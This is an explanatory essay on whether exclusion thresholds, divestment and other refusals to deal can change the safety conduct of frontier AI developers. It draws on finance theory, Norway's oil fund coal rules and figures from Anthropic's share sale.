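# Can exclusion thresholds and refusals to collaborate change the safety behavior of AI developers?

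## What refusal means and what AI developers depend on

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on investors and lenders for money, chip makers and cloud companies for computing power, researchers for labor, and customers to pay for the product. Any of these parties can refuse to deal with a developer it judges unsafe. The practice is much older than AI. Religious organizations began to shun shares in alcohol, tobacco, gambling and weapons companies in the 19th century, as Danthine and Hugard (2021) recount in *Divesting*, and student campaigns extended the practice to fossil fuels in the 2010s. People in finance have long disputed whether such refusals change what a company does or only who deals with it. The dispute now extends to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

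Suppose a pension fund holds $1 billion in shares of frontier developers. Its trustees announce that they will hold no developer with a safety grade below C on a public scale such as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which three of nine developers scored C or higher. They sell their shares in the rest to other investors. A year later, one of the excluded companies lets outside experts test a model before release for the first time. The trustees deserve credit for this only if their sale put some pressure on the company, that pressure favored testing over easier responses, and the company would not have opened its model to testers anyway.

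### Forms of refusal and reasons for it

The trustees' C is an exclusion threshold, a published numerical limit beyond which an investor or partner will not deal with a company. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil revenue in more than 7,000 companies, has used one. The Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies* allowed, but did not require, the fund to drop a mining company or power producer that drew 30 percent or more of its income from thermal coal, the coal burned in power stations. The guidelines barred tobacco producers outright. In November 2025 Norway suspended new exclusions pending a review. Norway's Ministry of Finance kept the 30 percent figure in *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), but only to identify companies that the fund might try to influence as an owner.

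Divestment means selling a holding, or declining to buy one, because of what the company does. Engagement means keeping the holding and using votes, meetings and public pressure to change the company. An investor can combine them. In October 2026 an expert committee advised Norway to try engagement first as a general rule and to keep exclusion for cases where engagement fails, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026).

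Shareholder votes may carry little weight at a frontier developer, though. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes its voting structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before first selling shares to the public. A company owned by the co-founders has 50.1 percent of the general vote, so all the other shareholders together could not outvote it. A separate trust elects most of the board.

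Conditional investment, also called tilting, means holding a company in a disfavored industry only if it has taken a stated corrective step. The imagined fund comes close to this, because any excluded developer can get back in by raising its grade. A fund that refused to own any AI company would not offer a way back. Outside finance, refusal to collaborate is the general term for withholding labor, research, computing power, services or purchases from a company because of its conduct.

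People refuse for different reasons, and what counts as success depends on the reason. *The Petroleum Fund*, the Norwegian government report that proposed the oil fund's ethical guidelines, separates the duty to influence the world for the better from the duty to avoid complicity in wrongdoing, and it rejects punishment as an aim for the fund. In its example, a person who holds the door open for a bank robber is an accomplice even if the robber could easily have got out alone. Owning shares might be similar. The report argues that an investor is rarely necessary to the harm, because trading shares has no direct effect on a company's capital, but that an investor who owns shares in a company likely to commit grossly unethical acts may still be complicit in them. Norway's ministry also gives avoidance as the purpose of exclusion in its *Ethical guidelines*.

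A trustee who sells a holding to avoid complicity has succeeded once the sale is complete, whatever the company does next, while one who sells to change the company has achieved nothing until it changes. Evidence about how companies respond is therefore relevant to refusal as a means of influence, but does not affect the argument from complicity.

### What a developer needs from others

Anthropic is the easiest developer to describe in figures because it has published a prospectus and sold shares. Equity, the money raised by selling shares, has the most willing providers. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that the company had expected $70 to $78 a share in November 2026, got $83, and enlarged the sale from 825 million shares to 980 million, raising $81 billion. The added shares were worth nearly $13 billion, enough to replace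 the imagined fund's $1 billion about a dozen times. Anthropic (2026) announced at the close of the sale that the underwriting banks had bought another 147 million shares. Investors had already bought $85.7 billion of shares in SpaceX in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

Anthropic was not short of cash before the sale either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its commitments to buy and lease computing capacity are several times that sum, so it may well need outside money again.

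A company that shareholders and bond buyers turn away can try to borrow from banks, private markets or other creditors who do not share the objection, as Danthine and Hugard point out. Some of the financing offered to AI developers comes from their own suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) listed potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

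Compute, meaning the chips and data-center capacity used to train and run AI models, comes from far fewer sellers. Forlini counted three main cloud suppliers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also invest in Anthropic and compete with it), along with SpaceX and four families of chip. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) also names the smaller firms Nscale and Lambda. By Kahn's figures, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX account for roughly four fifths of cloud commitments, or at least $389.9 billion of at least $475 billion.

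Anthropic has built software that shifts work between different chips and clouds, which gives it some protection if one supplier leaves. It is also starting to lease its own data centers. But *Anthropic, Amended*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027, before the capacity meant to replace them arrives. At full delivery, those agreements are worth about $3.1 billion a month. Even a developer with plenty of cash could struggle to fill a gap of that size in a single quarter.

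Customers are numerous and can leave quickly. Kahn put Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.28 billion, about 80 percent of it from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let the customer cut back or quit with little or no notice. PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 customers worth over $1 million a year each. Losing one customer at the bottom of that range would hardly affect a company of this size, but losing a thousand of these customers together would cut revenue by at least $1 billion a year, around 3 percent at the first-half rate. Anthropic has been trying to move business customers into multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, which would slow any such exit.

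Researchers are harder to count usefully than shares because they differ far more. A company might replace one engineer in a month but take years to replace a team that understands a particular training method. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine developers, so a researcher who leaves one has at least eight others to approach, and the developer can recruit from the same eight. Staff may also have some say from inside a company. For example, Anthropic's prospectus provides for a class of employee shares with votes on certain limited matters.

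### Four routes from refusal to conduct

Refusal can affect a developer most directly by making an input scarcer or more expensive. A developer that loses a lender may pay more for its next loan, and one that loses a data center may train its next model later. For money, the relevant price is the cost of capital, the yearly return a company must offer to attract shareholders and lenders. The effect of an investor's refusal depends heavily on whether the shares are new or already trading. When Anthropic issued new shares in November, the buyers' money went to Anthropic, but when those shares change hands on Nasdaq, the money passes from one investor to another. Danthine and Hugard therefore advise investors to concentrate exclusion on newly issued shares and on bonds.

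This route works only if substitution, the replacement of a refusing party by another who does not object, is limited. Suppose that refusers provide a share *s* of some input, and that others replace a fraction *r* of what they withdraw. The company then loses a share *s* × (1 − *r*) of that input. A $1 billion refusal in an $81 billion share sale makes *s* about 1.2 percent. If other buyers take up 99 percent of the refused shares, the company is short by $10 million. If a cloud company that provides a quarter of a developer's compute refuses, and its rivals can replace only half of that within a year, the developer loses an eighth of its compute for the year.

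Even a real shortfall may not improve safety. A developer with less compute might train a smaller model, or it might cut its safety testing instead. Danthine and Hugard raise a similar worry that polluting companies may put off cleaner technology when they are short of money.

A refusal can also reward a developer for meeting a threshold, if it comes with an offer to return. The imagined fund offers to come back at a C, and a developer has a reason to accept if the fund's return is worth more to it than the improvement costs. The threshold has to be public and within reach, and the developer has to believe that the fund will return. The threshold must also track the behavior in question. A company that gets 40 percent of its income from coal could get below a 30 percent threshold by buying an unrelated business, without mining any less coal. A company also has little reason to win back an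 investor whom others have already replaced.

Managers' pay affects the strength of the reward. Boards often tie bonuses to how a company's shares perform against others in its industry, so Danthine and Hugard expect little effect from excluding a whole industry, which pushes all its shares down together. They expect more from a rule that excludes one company but keeps others in the same industry. They also think the threat of future exclusion influences managers more than a sale that has already happened.

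A well-known fund that publicly drops a developer can damage its reputation regardless of how much money is involved, because customers, recruits and other investors learn something about the developer from the decision. The Norwegian committee thought such a signal would matter mainly when it carried new information and came from an investor known for expertise in the subject, and it did not expect a large effect on share prices. The audience must also care about the signal and have alternatives to the developer. Anthropic treats reputation as a business matter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to investors. But a company can often repair its image for less than it costs to change its conduct. Danthine and Hugard give the example of tobacco companies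 that reduced public disapproval by buying food businesses.

The remaining way refusals could influence developers is by adding to pressure for regulation. They may persuade lawmakers that a problem is serious, or weaken an industry's lobbying against new rules. Developers can usually replace collaborators who refuse, but doing so would not exempt them from a law that binds every developer in the country. A refusal that does the developer no direct harm could therefore still matter. But lawmakers would have to notice the refusal and act on it, the law would have to cover the conduct that the refusers objected to, and somebody would have to enforce it.

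### What counts as a change in safety conduct

Safety conduct is what a developer observably does to limit harm from its models. It includes testing for dangerous capabilities, giving outside experts access before release, building safeguards against misuse, pausing work when a test goes badly and keeping earlier commitments. A pledge to do these things is weaker evidence than doing them. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain risk thresholds. Anyone who had counted those pledges as conduct would have recorded an improvement that did not last.

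A developer's spending is a poor measure of its conduct. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, but that total does not show how much went on testing or whether anyone acted on the results. Size is no better a measure, since a developer can shrink and become more careless. A developer's share price can also change for reasons unrelated to its conduct. The chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that Anthropic's opening valuation was "too rich for our tastes". If enough investors agreed, the price would fall even if the company went on testing its models exactly as before. A higher cost of capital raises the company's costs, but it takes separate evidence to show that the company then behaved differently.

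A developer's conduct is hard to observe from outside. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents and on what companies choose to tell it, and it acknowledges that it cannot always tell poor practice from poor disclosure. The imagined fund could therefore raise a developer's grade by getting it to publish more about tests it already runs. The added disclosure may be useful, but it is a smaller change than running a new test.

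### What the company would have done anyway

If a company's conduct improves after a refusal, the effect of the refusal is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the refusal. Nobody can observe that alternative, which researchers call the counterfactual. In 2026 five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks, their written plans for handling severe risks, as deadlines under US and European law drew near. If the imagined fund had announced its threshold that spring, anyone who simply compared conduct before and after would have credited the fund with work that the companies' lawyers were already demanding.

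The usual remedy is to compare the refused developer with a similar one that nobody refused. Suppose the refused developer goes from two outside tests a year to five, while the other goes from two to four. The comparison suggests that two of the three added tests would have happened anyway and that the refusal accounts for one.

The accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the companies match, and refusals make good matches difficult. Investors tend to drop the worst performers, which have the most room to improve for any reason. A company that expects a threshold may reform before investors sell, so its biggest improvement falls in the "before" period. The comparison company also hears the announcement, and if it improves for fear of being next, the estimate comes out too low. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, which are events that affect some companies and not comparable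 others for reasons unrelated to how the companies would have behaved. Such events are scarce in AI because the world has only about nine frontier developers, and most of them face the same laws and rivals. Coal, tobacco and bank lending offer many more companies to compare.

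## Theory: how far divestment can raise a company's cost of capital

Economic theory gives a rough idea of how much divestment could raise the cost of capital in those industries. Most models predict a small effect when investors sell shares that already trade, because the price only has to fall far enough to attract other buyers.

### Why the price falls only part of the way

Suppose a company earns $8 a year per share, investors expect this to continue indefinitely, and a share costs $100. A buyer can expect a return of 8 percent, which is the company's cost of equity. Then some shareholders sell because they object to the company. Other investors have to own those shares, but they already held as many as they wanted at $100, so they will buy more only at a discount. If they are willing to buy at $99, the price falls to that level and the expected return rises to about 8.08 percent. The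 discount depends on what the buyers require, so it doesn't matter how strongly the sellers disapprove.

Buyers require a discount because holding extra shares in one industry means losing more if that industry does badly. But if those shares tend to rise and fall with the rest of the market, buyers can sell other investments and end up with nearly the same risk as before, so the discount is tiny.

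When the company next sells shares to raise money, it gets $99 for each one instead of $100, so its projects have to earn more to be worth funding. A $1 billion data center that would earn $80.5 million a year is no longer worth building if the cost of capital rises from 8 percent to 8.08 percent. Few projects have returns that close to the cost of capital, so a small rise changes few decisions.

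*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) uses this mechanism to model when a polluting company would reform. In the model, green investors refuse to own polluters, which leaves fewer investors to share the risk of owning them. Polluters' share prices fall and their cost of capital rises. A polluter cleans up once doing so costs it less than being excluded. Using parameter values they considered realistic, Heinkel and colleagues found that green investors had to control more than 20 percent of funds before any polluter would reform. They estimated that green investors actually controlled 10 percent or less. The threshold would be lower if reform were cheaper.

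### A formula for the effect

The most widely debated estimate comes from *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025), which reduces the problem to a few quantities that anyone can look up or guess.

When some investors divest, the others must hold more of the targeted companies' shares. If those companies make up a share *V* of the stock market, an investor who holds the whole market has a fraction *V* of their stock holdings in them. If investors with a share *g* of all wealth refuse to own the targeted companies, the remaining investors must hold all of those shares with only 1 − *g* of the wealth. Their fraction therefore rises from *V* to *V*/(1 − *g*), an increase of *V* × *g*/(1 − *g*).

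Only part of this increase adds risk. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the targets' returns and those of other stocks, where 1 means they move in lockstep. Other stocks then account for a fraction *ρ*² of the variation in the targets' returns. Buyers can offset that part by selling some of those other stocks, but they cannot offset the remaining 1 − *ρ*².

The last ingredient is the price of risk. The market risk premium is the extra yearly return that investors demand for owning stocks instead of a safe asset. Multiplying everything together gives:

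**added cost of capital ≈ market risk premium × *V* × [*g*/(1 − *g*)] × (1 − *ρ*²)**

Strictly speaking, this is the gap that refusal opens between the cost of capital of the targeted companies and that of the others.

Berk and van Binsbergen estimated the effect of divestment on the cost of capital using a US stock index and its socially responsible version, FTSE4Good. They treated the companies in the main index that FTSE4Good left out as the targets. These companies made up 27 percent of market value, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the other companies. Socially responsible funds held about 2 percent of mutual fund money, and the historical risk premium was 6 percent. The estimated increase in the cost of capital was 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points (the rounded inputs give 0.45 basis points). A targeted company with $10 billion of capital would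 have to earn about $440,000 more a year to satisfy its investors.

Other inputs raise the figure, but it stays small. The highest estimate of *g* they found, 33 percent, came from industry groups that promote this kind of investing, and it gives an effect of 10.6 basis points. They also tried a stricter definition of a target, counting only stocks that no socially conscious fund held. That lowered *V* to 18 percent and *ρ* to 0.8, and gave an effect of 0.79 basis points.

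The figures differ between versions of the paper. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*, an interview with Berk about an early draft, gives an effect of 0.35 basis points and says that at least 86 percent of investors would have to refuse before the cost of capital rose by one percentage point. In their 2025 summary of the published article, Berk and van Binsbergen give 0.44 basis points and say that objectors would need over 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect. With their inputs, the formula gives a similar threshold, a *g* of about 82 percent for a one-point rise. They also found little effect when companies entered or left the responsible index.

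### An illustration for AI companies

Nobody has published a calibration of the formula for AI, so the figures below are only illustrative. They assume a risk premium of 6 percent and a correlation of 0.8 between the targets and other stocks. The last column applies each result to $81 billion, the amount Anthropic raised in its November share sale.

| Targets' share of the market (*V*) | Wealth that refuses (*g*) | Added cost of capital | Added yearly cost on $81 billion |
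|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 6 basis points | $49 million |
| 25% | 50% | 54 basis points | $437 million |
| 2% | 10% | about 0.5 basis points | $4 million |

The top two rows might represent a refusal to own any large company that builds AI or supplies its chips and data centers. Raising the share of wealth that divests from 10 to 50 percent multiplies the effect by nine, because fewer investors remain to buy a larger number of shares. Even so, about 65 percent of wealth would have to divest to add a full percentage point to the cost of capital.

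The bottom row is closer to the case of a safety threshold that excludes one or two developers. Other investors can absorb a small target more easily because it hardly changes their portfolios. When a tenth of investors refuse companies worth 2 percent of the market, the others go from holding 2 percent of their portfolios in those companies to 2.2 percent. When the targets are worth 25 percent of the market, the others have to go to nearly 28 percent, and they will want more compensation for that. So a rule that singles out the worst developer has less effect on the cost of capital than a rule against the whole industry, although it sends a clearer message about conduct.

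The short formula also assumes that the targets' share prices are no more volatile than the market's, which is reasonable when the targets make up a quarter of the market but not when the target is a single AI company. Berk and van Binsbergen's full formula multiplies the result by the square of the ratio of the targets' volatility to the market's. If a developer's shares are twice as volatile as the market and have a correlation of only 0.5 with other stocks, the effect in the bottom row rises from about 0.5 to 4 basis points, which is still small.

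Whether such a small effect can change a company's behavior depends on what investors ask for. Berk and van Binsbergen consider decisions about how much to invest, and half a basis point will not stop a company from building a data center. But outside testing costs much less. An extra half a basis point would lower the value of a $1.5 trillion company, roughly Anthropic's value in November, by about $900 million if its cost of capital is 8 percent. A testing program that cost $50 million a year forever would lower it by $625 million. In theory, the company should therefore run the tests if doing so would bring back every investor who had refused. In practice, $900 million is 0.06 percent of the company's value, and its managers would struggle to notice a change of that size among ordinary daily price movements.

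### Where the estimate may be too low

Berk and van Binsbergen assume that every investor who does not object is willing to buy, but index funds hold each company in proportion to its size and do not buy more when someone else sells. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices* (Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which only active investors buy what green investors sell. If index funds hold 90 percent of the money belonging to investors who do not object, each active investor has to buy ten times as much as in the simpler calculation. By that reasoning, the 6 basis points in the AI illustration would become about 60.

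Cheng and colleagues simulated a market of 500 stocks in which green investors drop the 50 dirtiest over ten years. The dirtiest companies' cost of capital rose by 1 to 2 basis points when there were few green investors and many active investors. It rose by 18 to 24 basis points when green investors had 15 percent of the money and index funds had 90 percent of the rest. When green investors had 30 percent of the money, it rose by 41 to 49 basis points and share prices fell by 6 to 12.5 percent.

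The effect grew further when the excluded companies shared a risk, in this case that climate policy would hurt them, because buyers then had to take on many shares that could all fall at once. In the most extreme version, the cost of capital rose by 93 to 136 basis points, even though green investors had only 15 percent of the money. AI developers may also share such risks, for example a law that restricts the training of large models. This seems to be the best theoretical reason to expect broad divestment from AI to matter, though it depends on index funds staying passive and on the shared risk being large.

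Managers may also perceive a different cost of capital from the one a model predicts. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2025) found that since 2016, green companies have perceived their cost of capital as 1 percentage point lower than polluting companies have. That gap is more than 200 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. But concern about climate change surged among governments as well as investors in that period, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to divestment. *Counterproductive sustainable investing* also reports that polluting companies pollute more when they are short of money, so a larger effect on their cost of capital could increase pollution.

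The formula does not apply directly to private funding rounds. It describes a market in which many investors each hold a small share of every company and can trade at any time. In a private round, a few investors negotiate over new shares, and each may put a large part of its fund into a stake in one company that it cannot easily sell. There is no daily share price from which to calculate a correlation. If an investor pulls out, the company has to find another. Oehmke and Opp (2024), in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, cite work by Landier and Lovo in which this difficulty of matching companies with investors raises the cost of capital even when investors are indifferent to risk.

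So a refusal in a private round could have a much larger effect than the formula implies, or none at all, depending on how much worse the company's next-best offer is. If ten funds want a place in a round with room for five, the company replaces a refuser the same day on the same terms. But the round may fail if the refuser was the only fund willing to lead it. Outsiders rarely know how much worse the next-best offer is.

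### Selling compared with voting

An investor who sells also gives up a vote, and the buyer probably cares less about the harm than the seller did. For this reason, Berk and van Binsbergen recommend buying shares in objectionable companies and using the votes. There is some evidence that simply keeping the shares helps. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of them, with no sign of more shareholder proposals or more votes against directors.

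*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a single model. Each company does some harm unless it pays a fixed cost to become clean. Investors may be selfish or may give some weight to other people's welfare.

Suppose a tenth of investors divest, announcing that they will own only clean companies, and cleaning up costs a company $20 million. A dirty company's value then falls by a tenth of that cost, or $2 million. If it fell by the full $20 million, dirty companies would be so cheap that the remaining investors would want more shares than exist. A few companies may still clean up, because the divesting investors will accept a lower return from a clean company and so pay as much for it as others pay for a dirty one. But fewer than a tenth of companies will clean up, and possibly none.

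Refusing to invest in a single company does not change prices in this model, because the objectors swap its shares for those of other companies and the remaining investors make the opposite trade. That result is too strong for real markets because the model treats all companies as perfect substitutes, which amounts to setting *ρ* to 1 in the formula. Its direction is still consistent with the bottom row of the table.

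Voting, or voice, works better in the model because all the shareholders share the cost. Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million on incineration to avoid $350 million of harm from pollution in the Ohio River, but chose to pollute. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of the company, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million. The example is hypothetical, as there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision. Someone with a typical diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost 19 cents. Almost anyone who cares about other people at all would give up 19 cents to prevent that much harm, so a vote among such shareholders would have favored incineration.

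Divestment requires more altruism than voting, because investors who divest accept lower returns while everyone else shares the benefit. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody would divest unless some investors gave a stranger's dollar at least 4 percent of the weight they give their own. Voting would succeed as long as a majority gave a stranger's dollar any weight at all.

The case for voting fails if most shareholders are selfish, because they vote against the reform and exit then does at least as well as voice. Shareholders who care about the harm but ignore the cost of preventing it can also vote for too much prevention. The vote also has to be binding. Broccardo and colleagues note that founders who expect this sort of pressure may protect themselves with special classes of shares. Anthropic's co-founders already have a majority of the general vote, so the other shareholders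 cannot impose a safety measure on them however much they care. Like the Bronfmans, founders with large stakes would personally bear much of the cost, although they may care more about the harm than an ordinary investor does.

For exit to work, investors have to announce that they will refuse to hold dirty companies and then keep their word, even though they could earn more by quietly buying those companies once other companies have cleaned up. A fund that publishes its holdings, as Norway's does, is easier to believe. Exit can also push companies into reforms that cost more than the harm they prevent. This is a real possibility in AI, where people disagree about how much good a given safeguard does.

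However, the model takes people's values as fixed, which Broccardo and colleagues call its biggest limitation. A divestment campaign makes the news each time a famous institution joins it, while a shareholder vote gets a day or two of coverage at most. A determined minority may therefore achieve more by divesting, through reputation and politics, than the effect on the share price would suggest.

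Broccardo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to customers and workers. They expect a boycott by workers to be more effective than one by customers, because highly qualified workers are often hard to replace. This suggests that a hundred researchers might have more influence over an AI developer than a pension fund would.

### Paying for better conduct

Oehmke and Opp make the pessimistic assumption that companies can get unlimited money from investors who care only about profit. Exclusion then has no effect on the cost of capital. They find that what a large, harm-conscious fund could still achieve depends on which harm it counts.

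A fund with a "narrow mandate" counts only the harm done by companies it owns. It can bring that harm to zero, without giving up returns, by owning only clean companies. But this doesn't change how much harm companies do, because the clean companies would have been clean anyway and the dirty ones get their money elsewhere. A fund with an impact mandate counts harm whether or not it owns the company, and compares what happens if it invests with what happens if it does not.

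In a simple example, a company can make $10 million by a dirty method that does $20 million of harm, or $7 million by a clean method that does none. Its owner needs $3 million to switch. The narrow fund doesn't invest, and the company keeps using the dirty method. The impact fund will cover the $3 million if it values avoiding each dollar of harm at 15 cents or more. It could do this by overpaying for a bond that commits the company to the clean method. In this model, the fund has to lose money on the deal, because profit-seeking investors would already have funded an investment that paid a normal return.

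For the same reason, Oehmke and Opp rank investments by the harm avoided for each dollar spent, which can put some of the dirtiest companies near the top. The pension fund imagined earlier would do the reverse by dropping every developer graded below C. Unless its threshold puts pressure on the excluded companies, it is a narrow fund in their sense. An impact fund might instead offer a poorly graded developer cheap financing in return for letting outside experts test its models.

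Such a fund needs investors who will accept lower returns, and each of them would be better off if someone else paid. Oehmke and Opp see this as an argument for state-owned funds, which can spread the cost across all citizens. The fund also has to offer enough money to change what a company does. Cheap funding is most useful to a company that cannot otherwise afford to grow by the clean method, and a developer with as much cash as Anthropic is hardly in that position. To change such a developer's behavior, a fund would have to cover the full cost of the safer course, including any revenue lost to rivals while the developer holds back a model for testing.

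Their result also requires the company's choice of method to be visible, so that the parties can write it into a contract. A contract could require a developer to give outside testers 30 days with a model before release, and the testers would know whether they got the full 30 days. A clause that makes the developer act on what the testers find would be much harder to write.

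## Theory: when a threshold gives a company a reason to reform

Investors who cannot write a safety measure into a contract can still promise to return if the company adopts it. Leaving reputation and politics aside, the company then gains by reforming only if:

**increase in the chance of readmission × value of readmission > cost of reform**

In the earlier example of a $1.5 trillion developer, winning back the tenth of investors who had refused it is worth about $900 million, and a permanent outside testing program costs the equivalent of $625 million. The program pays for itself only if it raises the company's chance of readmission by at least about 70 percentage points. If the managers think there is only an even chance that the investors would return after the company adopts the program, they will not fund it.

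A blanket ban on AI companies makes the first term zero, because the investors stay away whatever the company does. The ban may still make capital slightly more expensive, but it gives managers no reason to spend money on testing.

A threshold can leave many companies with no reason to improve. Suppose a developer would need three such programs to reach the threshold. Together they would cost almost $1.9 billion, more than readmission is worth, and one program alone would leave the developer excluded, so its cheapest response is to do nothing. A developer far above the threshold has no reason to improve either, and could even cut some of its testing without losing an investor. A threshold therefore mainly influences companies just below it or in danger of falling below it.

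### A model of conditional investment

*Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2023) models this choice for a company that does some harm whatever its managers do, such as an oil producer. The managers can take a corrective action that reduces both the harm and the company's value. Nobody can specify the action in a contract beforehand, but investors can recognize it afterwards. Much AI safety work is like this. An investor may not know which tests next year's model will need, but can judge later whether the developer ran sensible ones.

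In the model, a large responsible investor first announces how many shares it will buy if the company reforms and how many if it does not. The manager then decides whether to reform. Investors see the decision and trade, and the company sells new shares at the resulting price to pay for an expansion that increases both its profits and its harm. The price is higher when ordinary shareholders have fewer shares to hold, so the responsible investor can reward a reform by buying shares.

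Edmans and colleagues compare a blanket ban to a flat salary, which keeps costs down but gives the manager no incentive. Conditional investment gives a company an incentive to reform, but it also helps a harmful company grow. If the investor's purchases would make the company 10 percent larger than it would be under a ban, conditional investment leaves less harm than the ban only if the reform cuts harm per unit of output by more than about 9 percent. If they would make it 50 percent larger, the reform has to cut harm per unit by more than a third.

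Under the model, bans are therefore better for industries such as controversial weapons, where managers can do little to reduce the harm, and conditional investment is better for fossil fuels, where managers could develop clean energy. People disagree about which of these industries frontier AI resembles. A threshold that developers can meet is the better choice if testing and safeguards remove most of the danger, but a ban is better if more capable models are dangerous whatever the safeguards, because even a reformed developer would use investors' money to build them.

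In the model, the advantage of a ban first rises and then falls as a company raises more outside capital. A ban is more powerful against a company that has to raise a lot, but reform also matters more in a company that is about to become much larger.

Both strategies are weaker when other investors buy the shares that the responsible investor leaves. Edmans and colleagues add a large trader who cares only about profit and buys half of those shares. If the responsible investor buys none of 100 shares, the trader buys 50 and ordinary shareholders hold 50. If the responsible investor buys 40, the trader buys 30 and ordinary shareholders hold 30. A promise to buy 40 shares therefore reduces ordinary shareholders' holdings by only 20, so it is worth about half as much to the company as it would be without the trader. The trader weakens a ban even more, because a ban leaves more shares to buy.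 The presence of such traders therefore favors conditional investment.

Landier and Lovo model the rule most like an exclusion threshold, and Edmans and colleagues discuss it in the November 2024 version of their paper. A fund caps harm and refuses to finance any company above the cap. Companies may obey the cap to keep the financing, even though it limits their output. In that model, an unconditional ban has no effect unless the fund is very large.

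### Investors who care too much to come back

In the main model of the 2023 version, the investor cares only about reducing harm and can bind itself to its promise. Under those assumptions, conditional investment often does better than a ban. Conditional investment becomes much less reliable if the investor can change its mind.

An investor who cares only about harm won't buy shares even in a reformed company, because the company still does some damage and buying its shares would help it grow. The manager expects this and never reforms. An investor who also wants profits buys some shares despite the harm, because they are cheap, and buys more if the company has reformed, since growth then does less damage. An investor who doesn't care about harm would buy the same number whether or not the company reformed, and so would not reward reform.

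In the current version of their paper, Edmans and colleagues focus on an investor who cannot commit to future trades. They find that companies reform only when the investor's social concern is at an intermediate level. With stronger concern, the investor keeps excluding the company even after good signs of reform, so its promise to return is no longer credible.

This is a difficulty for AI thresholds, because the people most eager to run one may be those most alarmed by the technology. A foundation that thinks frontier AI could kill everyone would find it hard to buy shares in a developer just because its grade had risen from D to C, and the developer's managers would know that. A promise to buy would be more believable from the pension fund imagined earlier, since its trustees want the returns and would probably welcome an excuse.

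Rules can also make a promise more credible. Edmans and colleagues note that some funds have mandates that fix their strategy, and that breaking one may lose a fund clients or get it into trouble with regulators. The UK has a "Sustainability Improvers" label for funds that invest in companies whose sustainability is improving. If a fund had a similar mandate for AI developers, they would have more reason to believe its promise.

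The revisions also changed the paper's conclusion about disclosure. In the 2023 and 2024 versions, better disclosure lowers how much readmission must be worth to a company for it to reform. Suppose 90 percent of companies that have reformed are rated as reformed, and so are 10 percent of those that have not. Reform then raises a company's chance of readmission by 80 percentage points, so readmission has to be worth at least 1.25 times the cost of reform. If the figures are 70 and 30 percent, reform raises the chance by 40 points, and readmission has to be worth at least 2.5 times the cost.

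The current version adds an opposing effect. Reform lowers a company's profits, and disclosure lets investors see by how much. If a developer delays a finished model for an extra month of tests and shareholders can work out the lost sales, the share price falls at once and the managers lose money on their own shares. The managers lose less if shareholders cannot see the cost. Disclosure makes both the reward and the penalty for reform more certain, so it can weaken the incentive to reform when the penalty grows more than the reward.

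An investor may be unable to act on private knowledge that a company has reformed. In the 2023 version, Edmans and colleagues consider an investor who learns this while the company's public rating is still poor. The evidence would justify buying the shares, but clients may see a badly rated company in the portfolio and withdraw their money. A fund with a published threshold would have the same problem if it learned privately that a D-grade developer had improved its testing.

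### How to pass a coal limit without mining less coal

The analysis so far has treated reform as the only way for a company to end its exclusion, but a numerical limit often allows cheaper ways. Under Norway's 30 percent rule for thermal coal, a company with 100 units of revenue, 35 of them from coal, is over the limit. If it sells a mine that brings in *x* units, its coal share becomes (35 − *x*)/(100 − *x*), which reaches 30 percent when *x* is about 7.1. The buyer can go on mining as before. Closing the mine would lower the share by the same amount, but the company would not be paid for it.

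The company could also keep all its mines and add about 16.7 units of other revenue, perhaps by buying a copper producer, since 35 is 30 percent of 116.7. In either case it has to go slightly further, because a share of exactly 30 percent still meets the threshold. If the coal price fell by just over a fifth, the company might not have to do anything, because its coal revenue would drop below 28 units even if it mined the same amount.

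The Norwegian government also set a limit of 30 percent on the share of a company's operations based on coal. This second limit helps when only the price of coal has changed, but a company can still lower both shares by selling a mine or buying another business.

Limits on the share of revenue from coal also favor large companies. A mining group with $200 billion in revenue, 10 percent of it from coal, sells $20 billion worth of coal and passes. A small company with $1 billion in revenue, half of it from coal, sells $500 million worth and fails. The German campaign group Urgewald counted 69 companies that the fund excluded under the rule. But Engineering News' *Norway wealth fund to tighten coal ban, add green infrastructure* reported in April 2019 that the rule missed Glencore, Anglo American, BHP and RWE. These companies are diversified, so even a very large coal business can be a modest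 part of their revenue.

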